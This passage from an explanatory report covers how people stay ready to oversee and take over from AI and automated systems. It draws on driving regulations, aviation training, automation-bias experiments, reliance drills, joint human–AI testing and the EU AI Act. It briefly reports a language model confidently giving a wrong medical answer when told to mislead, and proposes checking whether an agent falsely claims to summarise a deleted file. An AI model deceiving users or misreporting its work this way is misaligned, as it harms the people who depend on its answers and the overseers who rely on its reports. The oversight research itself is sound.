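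The main text has applied since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists four later supplements to the regulation, which cover matters such as lane changes and electrical interference but not takeover requests or driver monitoring. A fifth, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under a new UN regulation on automated driving.

A UN forum approved new rules for driverless vehicles in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They require an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human. The regulation is not yet in force. In a formal notice of July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and it would take objections from more than a fifth of them to block the regulation. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security company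 AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish features that need a person to take over from those that don't. Where a person is needed, the car must check that they are ready before handing over control.

### Where stopping is not enough

A stopped car can block an ambulance, as happened in San Francisco. Regulation 157 requires the system to make way for emergency vehicles while it is driving. But once the car has stopped because nobody responded, the system must switch itself off, and the car may not move again without manual input. If the driver has collapsed, the car stays where it is until someone else moves it. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must at least be able to change lanes while stopping, so they can reach a hard shoulder if there is one. Slower systems may stop in their lane.

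Regulators may not learn how often this causes trouble. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering standards body, points out that the draft of the new rules required manufacturers to report when a car failed to reach its safe state, but not when it stopped in an unsafe place. Under that draft, a car that reached its safe state by stopping across a fire station's exit would not have counted as a failure.

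An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its nearest equivalent to a minimal risk condition may be to hold the nose angle and engine power steady while the crew looks for the fault. That would probably have given the pilots of Air France 447 time to think, but it works only while the aircraft has enough height and fuel and no mountain ahead.

Designers can sometimes build in safe stopping points. For example, if an AI agent moves a customer database in small batches, and either completes or fully reverses each one, a person can stop it at almost any point and still have a working database.

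### Warning people early enough

An earlier warning could make some of these stops unnecessary. In Tempe, if the software had alerted the driver when it changed the pedestrian's label for the second time, she would have had about four seconds more than the actual alert gave her. But labels may also change when nothing is wrong, and a driver who hears an alert every few minutes will probably stop looking up.

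Suppose an AI handles 10,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. On a sensitive setting, it flags 40 of the errors but also about 500 correct cases (5 percent), so only about one warning in 13 is real. On a stricter setting, it flags 25 errors and about 50 correct cases, so about one warning in three is real, but it misses half of the errors. Which setting is better depends on how much time and effort a check takes and how much harm a missed error does. A designer could also use both, with a small mark on the screen for the sensitive setting and a sound for the strict one.

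A warning is also more useful if it specifies what the AI is unsure about. A driver can learn where to look from "Object ahead, type unknown" but not from "confidence 62 percent". Larwood and colleagues suggest alerting people when conditions approach the limits of what the designers planned for, although they admit that a system may have trouble detecting those limits. The driving experiments provide much better evidence on whether to use sound or vibration than on how to present uncertainty.

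No setting helps with errors the AI makes confidently. On the sensitive setting in the example, 10 errors still look exactly like correct answers. They may even become more dangerous, because users who have learned to check flagged cases tend to treat the rest as safe. Regulation 157 has the same weakness. It requires the system to recognise every situation in which it needs the driver, but a system that misreads the road without detecting its error won't issue a request.

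### Keeping people partly engaged

Another way to prepare people for a takeover is to leave them some of the work. Intermediate automation divides each task between the person and the machine. For example, the machine may suggest actions while the person chooses. Adaptive automation changes the division over time, so the person sometimes does the whole task and sometimes only monitors it.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested the adaptive approach in their 1996 paper, *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants flew a simulation much like the one from 1993, and for the first 40 minutes they missed many of the automated routine's failures. Some then did the routine's job themselves for 10 minutes, and after it resumed they detected significantly more of its failures. This worked whether everyone in a group took over the task or only those who had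 been monitoring poorly.

The remedy takes just ten minutes of manual work, but the experiment lasted only 90 minutes, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it would persist through months without a failure. Each time the task returns to people, they have to take over from the AI, so this should happen when they have little else to do. An adaptive system that returns work to people because the AI is performing poorly would give them more to do when they can least handle it.

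In a 2004 laboratory experiment, Kaber and Endsley varied both the level of automation and how much of the time the main task was automated. People performed best on the main task with a low level of automation. Intermediate levels improved their situation awareness but not their performance or workload. When the main task was automated for more of the time, people felt their workload was lower and did better at a second monitoring task. Combining the best level with the best schedule did not produce the best results, so a designer can't choose each separately and expect to get both benefits.

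Commercial systems are moving the other way. The road safety group ETSC reports in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a UN working party has endorsed rules allowing assisted cars to begin manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation. The driver must still supervise the car. Confirming each manoeuvre may be a nuisance, but it keeps the driver involved in choosing actions, the step at which the research behind the lumberjack hypothesis found the largest losses. It would help little, though, if drivers confirmed every manoeuvre without looking.

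### Checking whether the person is ready

A camera can more easily detect whether a driver is awake than whether the driver understands the traffic. The Tempe driver might well have passed the availability test in Regulation 157, since she was in her seat, awake and moving her head. That test is meant for cars whose drivers may look away until the car alerts them to take over, and it would be far too weak for a car that needs constant supervision.

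The regulation has a stricter test for the takeover itself. When a driver takes the wheel after a request, the system checks that they are attentive before it switches off, for example that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver can still override the system by steering firmly enough. The attention check would detect someone who grabs the wheel while half asleep, but not someone who looks straight at a hazard without noticing it.

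Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in the recommendations they accept. Office software could flag a reviewer who approves 200 recommendations in a row at two seconds each, because that reviewer is probably not reading them. A manager could then give the reviewer a break or less work, but reviewers who know they are being timed may wait longer before clicking. A more direct test is to insert a few known errors and see whether the reviewer catches them.

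### Should an AI fail gracefully or obviously?

Cummings complains that there is little agreement on how to test whether systems with AI can "gracefully fail". Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Taken literally, the two aims conflict, because an AI that gets slightly worse every week fails gracefully in one sense, but its users may never notice.

The two demands conflict less than they seem to, because Cummings is worried about how much harm a failure does and Bainbridge about whether anyone can see it. A system can lose only part of its function and still make the loss obvious. For example, during a takeover request, a car under Regulation 157 continues to drive, perhaps more slowly, while lights, sounds and vibration signal the change.

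To satisfy both, a designer would replace the gradual decline with a few distinct steps and announce each one. An AI that clears hospital scans might stop clearing them when its image quality checks fail, but keep sorting the urgent ones to the top of the list. The radiologists would then know which work had returned to them. The steps should be few, because people have to remember what the system does in each, and Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse operators.

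This solution works only if something detects the decline. If the AI gets worse because a new scanner produces slightly different images, its own checks may find nothing wrong. Evidence of the decline then has to come from outside the AI, and providing it is one purpose of the regular audits that Cummings recommends.

Suppose radiologists reread 20 of the scans that the AI clears each day and find every error. If the AI is normally wrong about 1 percent of them, they will find one or two errors a week. If its error rate rises to 5 percent, they will find about seven. Treating five or more errors in a week as a failure would catch the decline within a week about 83 percent of the time and give a false alarm in about 1.4 percent of normal weeks. These checks make a silent decline fairly easy to detect, but they take up half the time of a radiologist who reads 40 scans a day. They also take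 days to reveal a problem, so they would be useless for a car that misreads the road for three seconds.

### Letting people intervene without switching the AI off

Many systems only let people leave the AI running or stop it completely. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes a third option, in which a person changes what the AI does temporarily or in a single case. One of his examples is the emergency braking assistant in trucks, which may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch it off at such places and forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended it briefly and signalled when it came back on would avoid this.

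Herrmann orders interventions by how much thought they require. The simplest is to pause the AI and let it resume. More demanding ones include correcting a single decision, changing a threshold for a while, and adjusting several connected processes, which requires foreseeing how they will affect one another. He wants controls that are quick to reach, show who is in charge at any moment, and let people undo their changes. The system should also record each intervention, since one that people keep repeating reveals a problem that the developers should fix.

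The idea suits AI agents. A user who sees an agent about to email the wrong customers could forbid emails for the rest of the day and let it continue with everything else. The user would take back only a small part of the work, so they would need less time and understanding than for a full takeover. Herrmann adds that employees will dare to overrule an AI only if their organisation backs them.

There is little evidence for this proposal so far. Herrmann knows of no complete interface like this, only single features such as the party mode on a heating system, and he says that laboratory tests are difficult because interventions respond to rare problems that researchers can't easily reproduce. The automatic return to normal is also risky when the AI itself has degraded, because a timer could return a task to an AI that is still failing. The truck's braking assistant, by contrast, still works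 when the pause ends. A degraded AI should resume only after someone has checked that the fault is gone.

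## Training, drills and tests that keep people ready

A control that lets people correct or suspend an AI helps only if they can tell when to use it and can then take over the work. Organisations have to maintain both abilities in their staff through training, because designers can't build them into the machine, and then check that the training has worked.

### Practice by hand

Bainbridge's simplest suggestion for preserving manual skills is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers find that laughable, she wrote, they must provide simulator practice instead.

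US airlines do some of both. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, requires certain simulator exercises. Its 2017 safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, lists six kinds of manual flying that the agency had recently added to required airline training. They include recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings, the two problems that the crew of Air France 447 failed to handle.

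Practice at flying by hand on ordinary passenger flights remains voluntary. The FAA's advisory *Flightpath Management* (2022) says that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of a flight, usually the takeoff and landing. It recommends that airlines encourage them to do more, including flying the whole departure and arrival by hand at least periodically. It says the captain should decide case by case, considering the weather, the traffic, and the crew's fatigue and experience. It also advises airlines to take particular care over long flights with relief pilots, some of whom get little practice at the controls.

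The European Union's regulator, EASA, is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it agrees that constant use of automation does not maintain manual skills, but it wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise with passengers on board. It also advises airlines to check their flight data for any loss of precision. This caution is reasonable because a mistake made while practising on a real flight can endanger the people on board. European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except at takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

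Allowing pilots to practise manual skills may not change much on its own. *Safety Advisory 10B*, from RASG-PA, an aviation safety group for the Americas, describes many pilots as reluctant or unable to practise. It cites an airline industry survey of 5,650 respondents, who generally thought that manual skills can fade without regular use.

Nobody seems to know how much practice is enough. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. The kind of practice probably matters as much as the amount. The 747 pilots did worse at navigation and diagnosis than at hand flying, so a pilot who steers by hand while the computer still chooses the route is working on the skill that least needs practice. The FAA partly allows for this by treating manual flying as mental work too and suggesting that pilots practise with different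 systems switched off, including the flight director, a display that shows them how to steer.

### Simulators and faults nobody has seen

How realistic a simulator needs to be depends on what it teaches. According to Bainbridge, a very primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and simple pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise some faults. If a fault shows only in how the readings change over time, trainees need a simulator that reproduces those changes. To learn fast, precise reactions, they need an accurate and expensive one.

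No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how it would affect the process. Bainbridge concludes that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses. Trainers can use rare events that trainees don't know about, so that the trainees have to work out what is happening.

When the level reading on a tank starts to fall, an operator who has memorised that a falling level means a leak will look for one. An operator with a general strategy might first compare the reading with an independent gauge, because the sensor could be wrong, and then change one thing at a time and watch the result. This strategy also works for faults the trainer never considered.

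Written procedures can't replace training and drills, because they can't cover every possibility. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence the system lacks.

The FAA says pilots know many of the standard hand-flown exercises so well that good test results may show only that they can do those exercises. It recommends adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. It also reports that manual flying errors during abnormal events show a pattern of weak cognitive skills, such as assessing the situation and making decisions.

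There is fairly good evidence that familiar exercises are not enough. Bainbridge cites research showing that practice at recognising known faults does not prepare people for unknown ones, and the 747 pilots who said they had trained on puzzling instrument readings diagnosed them no better than the other pilots. There is less evidence that general strategies solve the problem. Bainbridge argues for them mostly by pointing to what a simulator cannot do.

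### Seeing the AI fail in training

People who practise a task by hand keep the skill, but they may still not notice when the AI does the task badly. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether experiencing failures in training teaches people to notice them. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Participants could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

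*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an early experiment in the series. During training, the diagnostic aid gave some participants false diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might fail. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they were no more watchful when the aid showed no alarm, so their added caution did not seem to extend to faults the aid failed to detect.

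Bahner and colleagues tested missed alarms with 24 engineering students. They warned all the students that the fault-diagnosis aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid detected all ten faults for half of the students and missed two of the ten for the other half. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, then missed the 10th and 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

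| What happened in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm in time | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm in time | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Each group had only about a dozen students, so these percentages are rough, but the first difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The warning alone did little. Students who had only been warned caught up after one real miss, so the training mainly gave the others the same lesson earlier, when a missed fault could do no harm.

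Experiencing missed alarms did not protect people against a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training has to include failures of each function the automation performs. For an AI that writes medical reports, that would mean showing staff both reports that omit a finding and reports that contain a false one. Trainers still have to know how the AI can fail, and their list of possible failures is likely to be incomplete when the AI is brittle.

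In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger experiment on wrong diagnoses with 88 students. All had first learned to diagnose the faults by hand and passed a test. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had experienced the earlier failure, 2 followed this later diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44.

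Five of the eleven students who followed the wrong advice had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen. So an employer can't conclude that staff checked the AI's answer just because records show they opened all the right screens.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey also co-wrote, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These results are consistent with that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, since a few students still followed the wrong advice after experiencing a failure. Each test also took place within a single day, so the results don't show how long the effect of experiencing a failure lasts. If it fades over months of good performance by the automation, staff will need to see further failures on the job.

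### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose reliance drills in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. In a drill, an organisation secretly worsens an AI's output to see whether the user still follows it. One of their examples is a group of doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients' emails.

| Step | What the organisation does | Example with patients' emails |
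|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the error | Picks a mistake that matters but is not too obvious | Adds a small but important medical error to a draft |
| 2. Assess the risk | Checks that it can stop the drill before anyone is harmed, and otherwise uses a training environment | Blocks the email from being sent, and lets doctors suspend drills when a reply is urgent |
| 3. Run the drill | Presents the flawed output at a time the user can't predict | Alters about one draft in a thousand |
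| 4. Look for side effects | Corrects any harm and watches for stress or excessive distrust | Explains to doctors that the AI makes mistakes but can also spot illnesses they might miss |
| 5. Correct overreliance | Begins with a warning and moves to training or redesign if the problem persists | Tells the doctor immediately, and considers a course if many doctors fail |

Generating the errors is easy. When told to mislead, the language model GPT-4o mini confidently gave the wrong heart condition as its answer to an exam question it usually answered correctly.

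Hunter and colleagues compare the drills to phishing tests, in which companies send employees fake scam emails. A closer equivalent is airport security software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then reveals that they were artificial. This gives screeners practice at finding objects they would otherwise almost never see.

But a doctor who finds a planted error may well trust the AI less, while a screener who finds an artificial gun has no reason to trust the X-ray machine less. Bainbridge objected to making a computer fail more often for this reason. Hunter and colleagues try to limit this loss of trust by debriefing users after each drill and keeping drills rare. If the AI already makes an important error in one email out of 100, planting another in one out of 1,000 increases the total by only a tenth.

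The Berlin experiment also provides some evidence on this objection. Reichenbach and colleagues found that students' trust fell sharply after one wrong diagnosis and took about 20 correct ones to recover. The students kept checking even after their trust returned. On average, they looked at 97 percent of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent among students who had not yet experienced a failure, and they took no longer to decide. Bainbridge was right that a failure damages trust, but here the damage was temporary and the better checking lasted at least two hours. However, checking took only a few clicks. If checking an answer takes as long as producing it, people who check everything save no time by using the AI.

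Drills may also make employees anxious about being tricked at any moment, and some may switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Hunter and colleagues rule out drills during real nuclear command operations, where misleading an operator is always too dangerous.

Drill results are also easy to misread. Suppose a doctor answers 50 emails a day and so gets about 12 drills a year. A doctor who catches nine out of ten planted errors has a 72 percent chance of missing at least one of the 12. If a single miss marked a doctor as over-reliant, the organisation would flag most of its careful doctors every year. Pooling the results of 30 such doctors would give 360 drills, enough to estimate the group's catch rate to within about three percentage points.

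People can miss an AI's error without being over-reliant on it. Hunter and colleagues define users as over-reliant when they try to follow the AI's advice on a problem they would solve better alone. A doctor who misses an error because they don't know the right answer would also have got it wrong without the AI, so they need medical training more than a reminder to be careful.

Hunter and colleagues did not test the drills, but they outline a trial in which at least 150 medical students would answer difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI plus one or two planted errors and feedback on them. The trial would show whether drills reduce overreliance and whether they also make people reject good advice. Without results from such a trial, the Berlin experiments are the nearest evidence. They suggest that drills are worth trying where an organisation can stop a planted error before it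 does harm.

### Testing people and AI together

An organisation can also look for these problems before it introduces an AI system. Joint Activity Testing measures how well people perform with an AI on cases the AI handles well, moderately well and badly, and reports the results for each group separately. Its developers describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

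In their 2025 study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past cases from intensive care. They rated how concerned they were about each patient on a scale from 1 to 10. A good judge would give high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. The participants worked under four conditions:

- without AI
- with a percentage showing how likely the AI thought an emergency was
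- with the AI's notes marking important data in the patient's record
- with both the percentage and the notes

Compared with working without AI, participants performed 53 to 67 percent better when the predictions were most correct and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. The notes made no significant difference when participants also had the percentage, but the notes alone had a similar, weaker effect.

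A fall of more than 100 percent is possible because the scores seem to measure how well participants separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI they rate their concern at 8 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a difference of 4 points. An improvement of 53 to 67 percent would widen the difference to between 6.1 and 6.7 points. A fall of 96 percent would leave almost no difference, and after a fall of 120 percent, their concern would be 0.8 points higher for the other patients than for the emergencies.

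An average can hide the cases where an AI makes people's judgments worse. If the AI's predictions on a hospital ward improved nurses' judgments by 60 percent for nine patients in ten and worsened them by 108 percent for the tenth, the average improvement would be 43 percent. A hospital that saw only the average would probably buy the system. For one patient in ten, though, its nurses would do slightly worse than if they had given everyone the same rating.

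The AI had trouble with some cases that nurses found easy without it, but its misleading predictions led participants to misjudge those cases too. The developers' later analysis suggests that participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions. The developers do not think lack of effort explains this.

Nearly all the participants were students, and a dozen nurses are too few to show how licensed nurses would do. The participants also judged written cases, whereas a nurse on a ward can look at the patient. But *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that found a similar effect in 27 radiologists, who read mammograms with what they believed were an AI's suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not come close to removing it. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46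 percent among very experienced ones.

Both experiments tested whether people resist wrong advice, which is only part of what they must do when an AI degrades. To look for a latent functionality gap, a hospital would also have to find out how its staff cope when the AI stops. It could test skill and staffing together by letting nurses use the system for several weeks, then switching it off during a simulated shift with the usual number of patients and counting the tasks left undone.

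AI Frontiers acknowledges that Joint Activity Testing requires expertise and is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone. Its developers are working on software to make it easier. They also warn against treating it as a way to find faults, fix them and declare the system safe. No test covers every situation, so they want evaluations to help staff recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted.

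### Keeping the overseers of AI agents engaged

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires, and they collect measures that might prevent this. Some aim to preserve skill by having staff regularly do their underlying task without AI, or rotate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. Others aim to preserve attention, such as enforced breaks and sharing the oversight of a long task among several people.

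An overseer could also record their own view before seeing the agent's. A manager who has written down that about 40 customers are owed a refund would be more likely to question an agent that proposes to refund 4,000. Nobody could do this for every action of an agent that acts every two seconds, so it suits the few decisions with serious consequences.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output, much as in a reliance drill. A reviewer who misses one might then take a break, change tasks or retrain. The proposal also includes testing the agent, for example by asking it to summarise a deleted file to see whether it reports that it cannot.

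Breaks, rotation and planted errors still work after an overseer's judgment has declined. Training people to notice when their attention is fading, which Mitchell and colleagues also recommend, is less promising because people judge their own situation awareness poorly.

An organisation's incentives can undo the benefits of training, drills and tests. An employee with a target for the number of approvals has a reason not to look closely, so Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop such targets and reward careful oversight. They also want agents' work approved by people who don't benefit from the approval. They admit that measuring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. Early evidence suggests that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. Much of the supporting research comes from older kinds of automation,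 and Mitchell and colleagues did not test their measures on people overseeing agents.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to overreliance, and override or reverse what it does. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

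The postponement moves the date from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. It still needed formal adoption when Shelby described it in July 2026.

Article 14 does not require a test of whether overseers can catch a failure or take over within a time limit. A developer could meet much of Article 14 with a clear display, a warning about overreliance and a stop button. AI Frontiers criticises it for requiring oversight without examining how AI changes the overseer's decisions. The Berlin experiments suggest that this criticism matters. The students had a warning, a display and the means to check, but most of those who had not experienced a missed alarm in training still failed to notice the first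 one in time.

The Act requires developers to test high-risk systems, so regulators could ask them to include the people who oversee those systems in the tests. British rules already come closer to requiring proof, because they make financial firms show that they can keep services running.

### What readiness costs

Practice takes up some of the time that automation saved. Suppose an insurance assessor needs 10 minutes per claim with AI and 30 minutes without it. If the assessor does one claim in 20 by hand, the average rises from 10 to 11 minutes. The company keeps 95 percent of the time it saved, and the practice produces useful work.

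Practice is harder to justify when failures are rare and it produces nothing besides readiness. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators whose system almost never fails have to practice outside their normal work, because they don't get the regular practice that frequent alarms provide.

Suppose a plant has 20 operators, and each spends two hours a month in a simulator at $50 an hour. The plant pays $24,000 a year for 480 hours of practice. If the practice raises the operators' chance of handling an automation failure from 50 to 90 percent, its value depends on how often such failures occur.

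| Failures that need a rescue | Practice hours per failure | Cost of each failed rescue prevented |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 480 | $60,000 |
| One every ten years | 4,800 | $600,000 |

The more reliable plant spends ten times as much for each disaster it prevents. That expense is easily justified if a failed intervention would release toxic gas over a town, but not if it would only delay some invoices. Bainbridge's conclusion therefore applies to systems where failures are rare and severe and only a person can step in.

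The plant could lower the cost by training only five of its 20 operators and always having one of them on duty. It would then pay for 120 hours of practice a year instead of 480. But it would depend on one person to step in, who might be ill or already dealing with another failure.
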